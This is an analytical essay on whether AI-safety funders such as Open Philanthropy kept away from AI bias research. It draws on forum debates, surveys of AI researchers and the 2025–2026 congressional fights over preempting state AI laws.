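The result resembles the conflict between selection rates and error rates in hiring, but it does not depend on a cut-off between people who pass and people who fail. It also applies to human judges and to conditions that are met only approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

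A researcher could admire this theorem without taking a political side, which makes it hard to argue that fairness research as such would have damaged a funder's scientific reputation. A narrower version of the argument still stands, because the theorem leaves people to choose between standards of fairness, and some researchers dislike arguing over that choice. In one forum discussion about what would make machine-learning researchers take AI risk seriously, a participant said he tried to ignore anything with "racial bias" in its title unless it was directly relevant to him. He was responding to a study offered as an example, and said its link to the culture war made him less likely to read it. This is direct evidence that the topic could put off a technical reader, but it is one comment, from somebody already interested in alignment.

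### When extinction was the embarrassing topic

A researcher who had started out in a large technology company's AI lab described the opposite experience in a forum thread in mid-2022. The researcher had tried to talk to colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Raising the subject was low-status and a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and rude because it implied that their own work might be harmful.

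The low status was partly political. The researcher imagined a colleague thinking that anyone who raised AGI was probably "anti-woke" and opposed Google's 2017 firing of James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo about women in technology. The colleague would also assume that such a person cared less about underprivileged people than about a remote possibility. The researcher wrote that staff at such laboratories were keen to join protests about hiring and pay, and that many were very good at the technical side of fairness.

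At that laboratory, then, it was interest in catastrophe that people saw as political, and they associated it with the right. If other laboratories were similar, a safety organisation that conspicuously avoided bias research would have confirmed the suspicion that it was right-wing. But the thread contains only one person's recollection, and the colleague's reply illustrates an attitude rather than quoting actual words.

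The researcher thought that better arguments would not help much, because engineers learn from their peers which moral problems are theirs to solve. The researcher's example was a recent open letter against GPT-4chan, a model that Yannic Kilcher had trained on a forum full of racist posts. He had used it to post more than 30,000 messages there without revealing that a machine wrote them. Many well-known researchers signed the letter within a day. The researcher hoped that alignment could one day gain the standing that fairness already had.

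The researcher asked whether humanity would be safer if somebody tripled the share of capable researchers who saw alignment as their responsibility, but all the newcomers cared more about protecting marginalised groups than about protecting open debate. One reader objected that Congress rarely makes progress on culture-war issues. The researcher answered that the aim was to change the machine-learning field, not Congress. Any funder who wants to please both audiences has a problem, because the associations that reassure engineers at Google may alarm a Republican senator.

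By about 2025 some effective altruists were complaining that AI safety groups had gone too far in seeking credibility. One essayist wrote that organisations founded by effective altruists were gaining "conventional credibility" by working on "more mundane and lower stakes questions", and that this had brought them better staff, more connections and more influence. The essayist also described an introductory AI safety course in which the easiest summary of the risks covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophe. Some people who had finished the course seemed not to know that anyone worried about extinction.

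The essayist worried that organisations would forget their original purpose, and a reader added that tackling "hot-button issues, like discrimination" brings more status in the wider world than reducing the risk of extinction. Neither gave figures, and both meant credibility with governments and employers as well as researchers. Still, both criticised the strategy, so they had no reason to exaggerate its success.

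Forum members have also argued about whether fairness researchers are technically competent. In a 2023 thread, one participant divided effective altruism's critics in AI ethics into two groups. The first was academic philosophers who, the participant claimed, could not complete a beginner's programming exercise and did not know how a language model works. The second was the researchers around Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias. The participant considered them harsher about effective altruism but "much more technically proficient", and thought they could help the British government test AI models.

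Others in the thread disputed the division. One had seen no evidence that most people at FAccT, the main fairness conference, were hostile or unsophisticated, and thought forum members paid too much attention to angry people on Twitter. Nobody compared publications or any other measure of skill. But if the participant was right about the researchers around Gebru, a funder who avoided them to look scientific would have lost capable collaborators and might have looked unscientific to anyone who knew their work.

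### Who owns the word "safety"

Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, collected complaints that the term had come to cover everything from extinction to the ethnic mix of generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, wanted one name for preventing that and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly, arguing that it is "usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name their specific worry, such as deepfakes. His institute also makes grants, so he is the closest to a funder in this dispute, but his advice was about wording and did not explain what the institute would fund.

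The complaint has some merit. A researcher who hears that a company has doubled its safety team cannot tell whether the new staff are studying loss of control or filtering insults. In the 2022 forum thread, another participant noted that OpenAI's account of the risks of DALL·E 2, its image generator, focused on issues such as the model's tendency to draw flight attendants as women. The participant thought that anyone who learned about AI risk from that document would believe such stereotypes were among the biggest dangers.

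Albergotti took the argument further and compared AI safety with the US workplace safety agency, which would do its job badly if it also had to deal with discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. The comparison supports giving an agency a narrow remit, but it applies less to foundations, which can fund fairness research under one name and alignment research under another.

The history of the word "safety" is also in dispute. Yudkowsky guessed that people working on bias were deliberately broadening its meaning to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and company teams had always used the word broadly. She said the British government narrowed its meaning in 2023, when it set up an institute to study advanced AI.

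*Concrete Problems* does not fully fit either account. Amodei and colleagues noted that people often used "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, which is narrower than Nelson's sense. But they counted a broken vase as an accident and work on aircraft collision avoidance as related. The effort to win over machine-learning researchers had therefore broadened the term well beyond extinction, and bias research had played no part in that. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum later warned that researchers already worry about accidents such as self-driving car crashes, so they may agree that accidents matter without having superintelligence in mind.

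Yudkowsky's answer was "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name whose meaning nobody could broaden. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, used the name in at least one post (MIRI, 2023), adding "alignment" in brackets, presumably so that readers would understand it. One critic of the movement wrote that the term had not caught on and that people who worried about extinction no longer had a name they all accepted. The name was also unlikely to win scientific respect, because it referred directly to extinction, which some researchers were already embarrassed to hear discussed.

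Other terms have had similar trouble. One forum member expected "catastrophic risk" to eventually include accidents that kill dozens of people, and an alignment researcher thought "alignment" was already losing its meaning. People stretch any label that brings money and attention, so refusing to fund bias research would have done little to protect the term "AI safety".

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects the division and argues that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without "arbitrary distinctions". A funder who accepts this can still think preventing extinction is more valuable than making loans fairer, but can't turn down a good fairness project merely because of its field.

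### What AI researchers worry about most

Nobody appears to have asked machine-learning researchers whether a fairness grant would lower their opinion of the funder. The nearest evidence is about which risks they take seriously. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

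| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Bias came ahead of existential risk by only about 40 answers, and the order depends on how the answers are grouped. Existential risk combined with alignment and control makes up as much as 7.4%, well ahead of bias alone, while bias combined with inequality makes up as much as 8.3%. Neither topic looks like a fringe concern compared with the other, though most researchers worry first about something else.

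The response rate was low. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. They assume that those who answered were more interested in such questions than most. The survey was in English only, and the answers are more than two years old. Men made up 81% of respondents, which matters here because 4% of men named bias, compared with 8% of women. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

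People may take a worry seriously even if they don't rank it first. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concedes that the figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. If so, the topic was less embarrassing by 2024 than it had been for the researcher at lunch.

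Other recent surveys asked different questions, and the following two results do not show how researchers rank bias against catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. A 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, which had a response rate of about 8%, found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

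A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gives a very different impression because it asked directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These figures are consistent with the later survey, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about criminals using AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers to such questions depend substantially on wording and that selection effects may distort who takes part.

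AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, has defended it against the charge that unconcerned people gave up halfway. According to its *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, so drop-outs could hardly have changed the result. That figure does not show whether worried people were more likely to start the survey.

At least one machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey resented its emphasis on extinction. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he regretted taking part. He called the scenarios vague and thought they served as "a smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems that AI was already causing. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers believe in existential risk. Van Erven was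 only one of thousands of respondents.

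## The argument that keeping a distance was a mistake

Those who favored avoiding bias research worried about what AI safety might lose by being associated with it. Critics object that this policy neglected the people whom biased systems hurt and turned away potential allies. The second objection is easier to test, because Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws since 2025, and groups concerned with discrimination, child safety and catastrophic risk have had to decide whether to work together.

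### Who bears the cost

Suppose a foundation thinks a bias project is good value but turns it down because Republicans dislike the subject, in the hope of a law that will protect everybody. The people the project would have helped, such as qualified applicants whom a faulty hiring tool rejects, lose that help. They had no say in the strategy, and many belong to groups that have faced discrimination for generations. Comparing the total benefits of the law and the project doesn't account for who gives up what. Also, if funders drop a subject whenever one party objects to it, politicians learn that objecting works, and they could use the same method against AI safety.

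Civil-rights groups have mostly made this kind of argument about legislation, not grants. National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) is a letter to Congress from organisations "committed to protecting civil rights", among other aims. They objected to a proposed ban on state AI laws because AI increasingly affects "hiring, housing, healthcare, policing, and financial services", and states had acted to protect people in those areas. A year later, Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, said a draft federal AI bill "trades away" civil-rights and child-safety laws "for nothing in return", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Her criticism of the bill is close to the moral objection, since she was describing a bargain that gives up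 some people's protection for someone else's goal.

Blocking a state law takes away a protection that people already have, whereas refusing a grant leaves them where they were. Every donor refuses more good projects than it funds, and one who spends everything on preventing pandemics does not make the victims of hiring bias worse off. The objection is therefore weak against a funder who thinks other work does more good. It is stronger against one who would have funded bias research if a political party had not disliked it, and strongest against an organisation that helps to remove other people's protections in return for rules on catastrophic risks.

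A defender of the strategy can answer that people who face discrimination would also die in a catastrophe, so they too benefit from preventing one. This is true, but it supports the strategy only if staying away from bias work makes a law to prevent catastrophe more likely.

### The left as the readier ally

A reader commenting on the 2026 forum essay that compared AI risk to an asteroid argued that safety advocates had shunned their natural allies. The reader said the left had decided years ago that people should not use AI or help build it, and that governments should restrain it with regulation. The right had nothing comparable, in the reader's view, since its talk of beating China encouraged an arms race. But people in AI safety were "allergic to the left", and many went to work for the leading AI companies, which then raced each other and took government work. On the left, the reader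 argued, they would have learned to distrust the profit motive and might have opposed the companies from outside. The reader called this one of the community's biggest missed chances.

If companies are the main obstacle to regulation, as they were for climate policy, a movement that relies on them for jobs and access to models will find it hard to oppose them. That reliance may grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects that employees of the leading AI companies will become very rich as their employers go public, and that many will spend some of the money on AI policy. He does not attribute this to anyone's attitude to the left. The reader gave no evidence that a friendlier attitude would have kept safety researchers out of the companies, which also offered high pay and the most advanced models. Someone else in the discussion thought most people at the companies were fairly apolitical and just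 liked interesting technical work.

The same respondent replied more seriously that much of the left thinks "AI is a scam". On this account, people on the left avoid AI because they don't believe it works. An alliance would tie the safety movement to people who reject its central premise, that AI will transform the world. If those people were right, there would also be little reason to worry about AI. The first reader answered that the left held a range of views and cited two left-wing writers who had described AI ending human life, but a third participant thought both were invoking extinction for rhetorical effect in essays about cultural decline. The respondent accepted that some prominent figures on the left, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, took extinction seriously. But Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis were also worried about AI, and their party held power.

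Like polarisation, this doubt matters less to advocates who want only modest rules. A senator who thinks AI is overrated may still vote to make companies report accidents, because reports also help to expose fraud and discrimination. Critics of the industry disagree this deeply on the right as well as the left. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Joe Allen, a writer who works with Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. It also quotes Roger McNamee, an investor who thinks that applying statistics to stored data cannot produce an existential risk unless it causes mass unemployment and then a revolution. McNamee believes the companies began talking about extinction to make their products look groundbreaking.

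The reader who wanted an alliance with the left also had a reason unrelated to votes. The reader thought AI would most likely kill everyone by first giving a few people extreme power over the rest, and that many safety proposals made this worse by reserving AI for the powerful. If so, the left's suspicion of concentrated power would be intellectually useful to AI safety, and research on holding companies to account would help prevent catastrophe. Someone who expects the danger to come from an AI that escapes human control has less reason to accept this argument.

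A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that AI safety could avoid choosing a side by having open partisans in both parties, as successful lobbies often do, instead of asking everyone to stay neutral. The contributor still thought most of the movement should remain nonpartisan, but warned that neutrality had drawbacks, including a shortage of money for research on political questions.

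### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill that President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The ban would have preempted (overridden or blocked) most state rules on AI, whether they dealt with discrimination, chatbots for children or catastrophic risk, so groups with little else in common had a reason to oppose it.

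A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so with every Democrat against the ban, they could lose three votes and still win. Woolf names Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as three Republican senators who rebelled. The loudest Republican opponent was a fourth senator, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

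Several organisations coordinated the opposition. Demand Progress, a technology-policy non-profit, organised more than 140 civil-society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Encode, an advocacy group that also sponsored California's law on frontier AI, says it built the coalition and still runs it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, campaigned alongside a child-safety group, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce AI Safety Laws*. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told CalMatters (2025) that pressure from a wide range of groups was key. The groups included the Teamsters union, the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and the National Association of Evangelicals.

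Each organiser has an interest in emphasising its own role. Their accounts make clear that safety groups worked directly with consumer and child-safety groups, but do not establish that civil-rights groups planned anything with Bannon, who appears to have used his own contacts.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, had to connect it to the budget to keep it in the bill, so he tied it to federal grants for AI and broadband. Opponents then warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of $500 million in new money, which gave state officials another reason to object. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they could not support taking away states' powers "to protect our citizens".

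Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes a compromise that Cruz and Blackburn agreed on Sunday 29 June. The compromise shortened the ban to five years and was meant to exempt laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices and likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal think tank, produced an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day, while Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the ban. The Senate agreed early on Tuesday by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting to keep it.

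The vote count makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz himself voted for removal once he saw he had lost, and he said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

Republicans gave reasons that had little to do with racial or sexual discrimination. Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", quoted in R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the ban would undo a child protection law her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not be back for two years to respond. Bannon objected to leaving "tech bros" unregulated for a decade. The warning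 that the ban threatened state laws on AI and civil rights came from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an outline reported by IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

Cruz tried to cast suspicion on the civil-rights groups' involvement. WPLN reported that the opponents he blamed included "radical left-wing groups" who wanted to "mandate woke AI". People who want AI safety to keep its distance fear this kind of charge. It didn't save the ban, but Cruz made it while explaining his defeat, so we can learn little from the episode about what an earlier, better-organised attack of this kind might have done.

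Transformer called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Its writer thought the Senate would probably have passed a ban that blocked only state rules on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm from large models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The compromise makes this plausible, because Blackburn was ready to give up state rules on catastrophe and discrimination as long as children and artists kept their protection. Neither safety groups nor civil-rights groups could have persuaded her with their own main concern, but both benefited from her concern for children and artists.

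The vote gives the strategic objection only partial support. Democrats supplied most of the votes that Blackburn's amendment needed, so safety groups could not have won without the party that also defends bias rules. But those Democrats would have opposed the ban regardless of what any foundation had done about fairness research. A provision that threatened all the groups and a date for the vote were enough to bring them together, without a common funder or research agenda. A donor who had stayed away from AI ethics for years could still gain from this alliance, and a record of supporting bias research would not obviously have helped to persuade Blackburn.

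Such an alliance can last beyond one vote. Late in 2025 Trump wanted a similar ban in the annual defence bill, but Republicans dropped it. ARI credited this to a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and others (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). That December Trump instead signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But the alliance committed its members to little. In March 2026 Blackburn published her own draft law to replace the "patchwork" of state rules with "one rulebook" on AI (Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

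### The campaign against the Great American AI Act

The 2025 ban offered safety groups nothing in return, but the Great American AI Act offered them a lot. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the act on 4 June 2026. Leicht describes it as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with stronger enforcement and more support for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

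ARI opposed the draft and advertised against Trahan in her district. By Leicht's account, the campaign was "silent on the safety merits" and focused on preemption, which it linked to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht says he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries that politicians who care about frontier AI but disagree with ARI's allies on other subjects may now expect an advertisement against them if they propose a compromise.

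ARI's own account confirms the themes but describes them differently. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie writes that two advertisements, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", highlight AI's risks to children and civil rights. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said Congress had many ways to pass federal safeguards "without sweeping away kids' safety, civil rights, and privacy protections at the state level". By this account, ARI was defending existing state protections and did not oppose federal rules as such.

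The timing also weakens part of Leicht's complaint. ARI announced the advertisements on the Monday and the draft came out on the Thursday, so the advertisements could hardly have addressed the details of its safety rules. Trahan had already said she was working on a bill that would override state laws, and ARI was trying to stop her from putting her name to one. The audience may also explain the themes, since Democratic voters in Massachusetts are more likely than Republican senators to respond to an appeal about civil rights.

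The partners of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in the campaign included Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, Design It For Us and Massachusetts chapters of Indivisible, a progressive movement. Their petition had just over 4,000 signatures when the advertisements began, a small number for a state of about seven million people. In a separate letter to Trahan, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), more than forty civil-society groups warned that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against sexual deepfakes and laws elsewhere that require safer online services for children. ARI also held a press conference with union leaders, civil-rights advocates, child-safety campaigners and legal scholars, according to its *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI Act Preemption Proposal*.

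Here a safety group could have accepted rules on catastrophe and let other groups' state laws be preempted, the bargain the moral objection condemns. ARI refused. Leicht thinks the alliance left it little choice, because most of the coalition would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow AI safety rules. He traces the commitment to the 2025 campaign, and describes the partners as so varied that they could agree on little except blocking things. For someone whose overriding aim is to prevent extinction, this limit on bargaining is the alliance's main drawback. Leicht proposes a wider range of safety organisations with separate donors, so that some could bargain while others held out.

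The safety groups did not all take the same position on the draft. ArcaMax reported that the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed preemption. LawAI, whose analysis had helped undo Blackburn's deal, called the draft a comprehensive safety bill and argued for fixing its faults.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It applied only to developers of the largest models and narrowed preemption of state law to the catastrophic risks it covered. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Trahan's office. The narrower preemption also reduced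 the conflict between safety and civil rights, since a state could still punish an employer for using a discriminatory hiring tool.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the changes, and this time it argued about safety at length. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks. It also said that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report violations, and that the private auditors the bill relied on would take years to set up, while preemption would start immediately and never expire. Leicht's description therefore fits the advertisements better than it fits ARI's work as a whole.

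Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan then proposed turning the bill's preemption from a ceiling into a floor, so that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones but not weaker ones. If the federal law gave companies three days to report a serious accident, a state could shorten the deadline to one day, which the ceiling would have prevented, but could not extend it to a week. Trahan published a summary of the change on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also expand accident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

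These changes suit both civil-rights and safety groups. They also fit Leicht's view of ARI's campaign, which he thinks was a bet that waiting would bring a better deal. But ARI's advertisements may have contributed little, because the sponsors also negotiated for weeks with groups such as Public Knowledge, and the election changed who would control Congress.

State officials of both parties want something similar. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to deal with national and international risks and leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, proposed much the same division. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, wanted one standard for all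 50 states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Stopping preemption in Congress has not protected every state law. Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

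Obernolte has not agreed to the floor, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, so her bill would need at least four Republican votes to end debate, and then President Trump's signature.

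## Whether these were the funders' actual reasons

The arguments for and against avoiding bias research don't show why funders avoided it, because a foundation may act on a good argument, a bad one, or none at all. The best evidence would be a record of someone at a foundation turning down a fairness project and explaining why. The most useful public evidence is less direct and comes mainly from forum exchanges in 2024, in which the largest catastrophic-risk funder, its adviser and their critics argued about political associations, especially with the right.

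### What Open Philanthropy said about its politics

The fullest statement from the funders' side is *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy. On 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump's election victory, he posted a list correcting what he considered misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants.

Muehlhauser wrote that reducing catastrophic risk from AI through public policy was not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in the field leaned left and had mostly left-leaning contacts, as AE Studio's survey had also suggested, so he thought work with conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected". He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects of this kind to several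 donors.

Like people who want AI safety to stay away from bias research, he thought the field needed both parties and leaned too far towards one of them. But he proposed bringing in conservatives and didn't suggest dropping any subject. He never mentioned bias research, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had praised it and left it to others. He didn't mention the field's standing with machine-learning researchers either, so his statement doesn't support the idea that scientific credibility was the reason.

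Muehlhauser also warned readers against guessing why Open Philanthropy had declined to fund somebody. He wrote that they could learn nothing about the reason from the refusal alone, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often, he said, his team liked a project but thought another organisation was better placed to support it, or his team had other priorities that quarter. The warning is sound and applies equally to guesses about fairness grants, though a funder with an embarrassing reason might say the same.

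He said his team had mainly paid for training people and for basic research, because it was unsure which AI risks were worst and what would reduce them. It had also funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy evidently did not require grantees to share its beliefs, although funding a sceptic about catastrophe is different from funding a study of discrimination.

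### The dispute over right-of-centre grantees

Muehlhauser posted his list during an argument about whether Good Ventures would fund anyone on the right. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk. He had claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He said this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with the right.

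Habryka said his comment was partly speculation based on things he had heard, though he was confident about the broad pattern. He also had reason to be aggrieved, because Good Ventures had stopped funding his own organisation. That doesn't make him wrong, and losing the funding may have put him in touch with others who had lost theirs. But his evidence was mostly private conversations that nobody else could check.

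On 4 November, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024) asked charities how a recent change at Good Ventures had affected them, and another forum member later pasted in Habryka's comment. Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false," without giving evidence. Habryka answered that several people at Open Philanthropy or close to it seemed to agree that it was very hesitant to fund anything right-coded. Someone else pointed to its support for Civita, a think tank that discusses foreign aid with conservative Norwegian lawmakers. Habryka thought this irrelevant because he was talking about US party politics.

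He then gave a language model a list of 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had made or recommended since January 2024. The model found no right-of-centre American political organisation on the list. After a reader suggested asking the same question about the left, the model picked out 11 grants, or about 7% of the list.

This count is rough, and none of the 11 grants was for AI policy. They went to groups working on housing, global health, economic policy and alternatives to meat, among other things. Some of the labels are also doubtful. For example, the model labelled two housing groups left-of-centre, although many conservatives and libertarians also want to make it easier to build homes. The count may be some evidence about the foundation's other programmes, but it can't show how Open Philanthropy treated a conservative group that wanted to work on AI.

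Muehlhauser gave better evidence. A reader noticed that he had mentioned recommending right-of-centre projects to "several funders" without saying whether Good Ventures was one of them. On 19 November Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said "some time ago" that it didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were far from the blanket refusal Habryka had described. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, but got no answer in the thread.

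Muehlhauser thought these limits should make little difference to anyone's plans. Other donors had millions or perhaps tens of millions of dollars available for such work, but his team had found only a few projects that met its standard in years of looking. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do good work in this area, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both could be right, since conservatives who expect a refusal may never apply, and the funder then sees a shortage of good conservative projects. The same could happen with fairness researchers, so a lack of applications from them wouldn't prove that funders had always been open to them.

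Habryka also accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon had placed fellows with two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Open Philanthropy had also funded AI policy advocacy by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, although apparently before Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024.

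On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. It played down the change because it could already send many such projects to other donors. But the range must have been narrower before, so Habryka seems to have been right that a limit existed but wrong about how strict it was.

### Why avoiding the right is a different motive

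A funder afraid of looking left-wing should be keen to fund conservatives and wary of bias research, but Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some of the conservatives. If it wanted to protect Moskovitz's standing with Democrats, as Habryka believed, a grant for bias research would have done no harm and might have helped. Moskovitz was also one of the largest donors to Democratic campaigns. Anyone who wanted to portray AI safety as a left-wing cause could point to those donations, which were far more conspicuous than a university grant to study hiring software.

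The donor and its adviser may have had different worries. Muehlhauser's team wanted more contact with conservatives, while Good Ventures wanted to leave some conservative advocacy to others. A fairness project would normally have needed approval from both, so the adviser could have rejected it for looking left-wing even if the donor had no objection. This would reconcile the party-political explanation with the evidence about Good Ventures, but neither Muehlhauser nor Habryka described such a case.

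A funder may be reluctant to fund the right for more than one reason. A forum member in Tremlett's thread didn't mind if Good Ventures refused right-wing projects because it thought their ideas were bad. He was more troubled that it might like some of the ideas but refuse them to keep its influence with Democrats. An alignment researcher in another discussion defended that second motive, saying it could be reasonable to give up a lot of AI safety funding for political influence, depending on how much influence was gained. Both men were reacting to Habryka's account, and neither claimed to know what Moskovitz thought.

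### What Moskovitz said about reputation

The change that Tremlett asked about had begun in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said that it had expanded too fast, and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly and had time to engage with. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made. The announcement did not mention party politics or AI bias.

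Moskovitz gave a fuller account when he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He disliked the phrase "PR risk" because he thought it was too narrow. Supporting a project also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He worried about retribution for his work in national politics. He also described finding out that he had paid for a platform used by somebody he loathed.

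One of Moskovitz's examples was a 2019 grant from Good Ventures to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed him, and a public clarification helped only a little. A fairness grant would have to hurt AI safety in the same way, through critics who hold a donor responsible for its grantees' politics. But Moskovitz used the episode to explain why he couldn't escape blame by letting someone else choose the grants, and he did not conclude that he should avoid left-wing causes.

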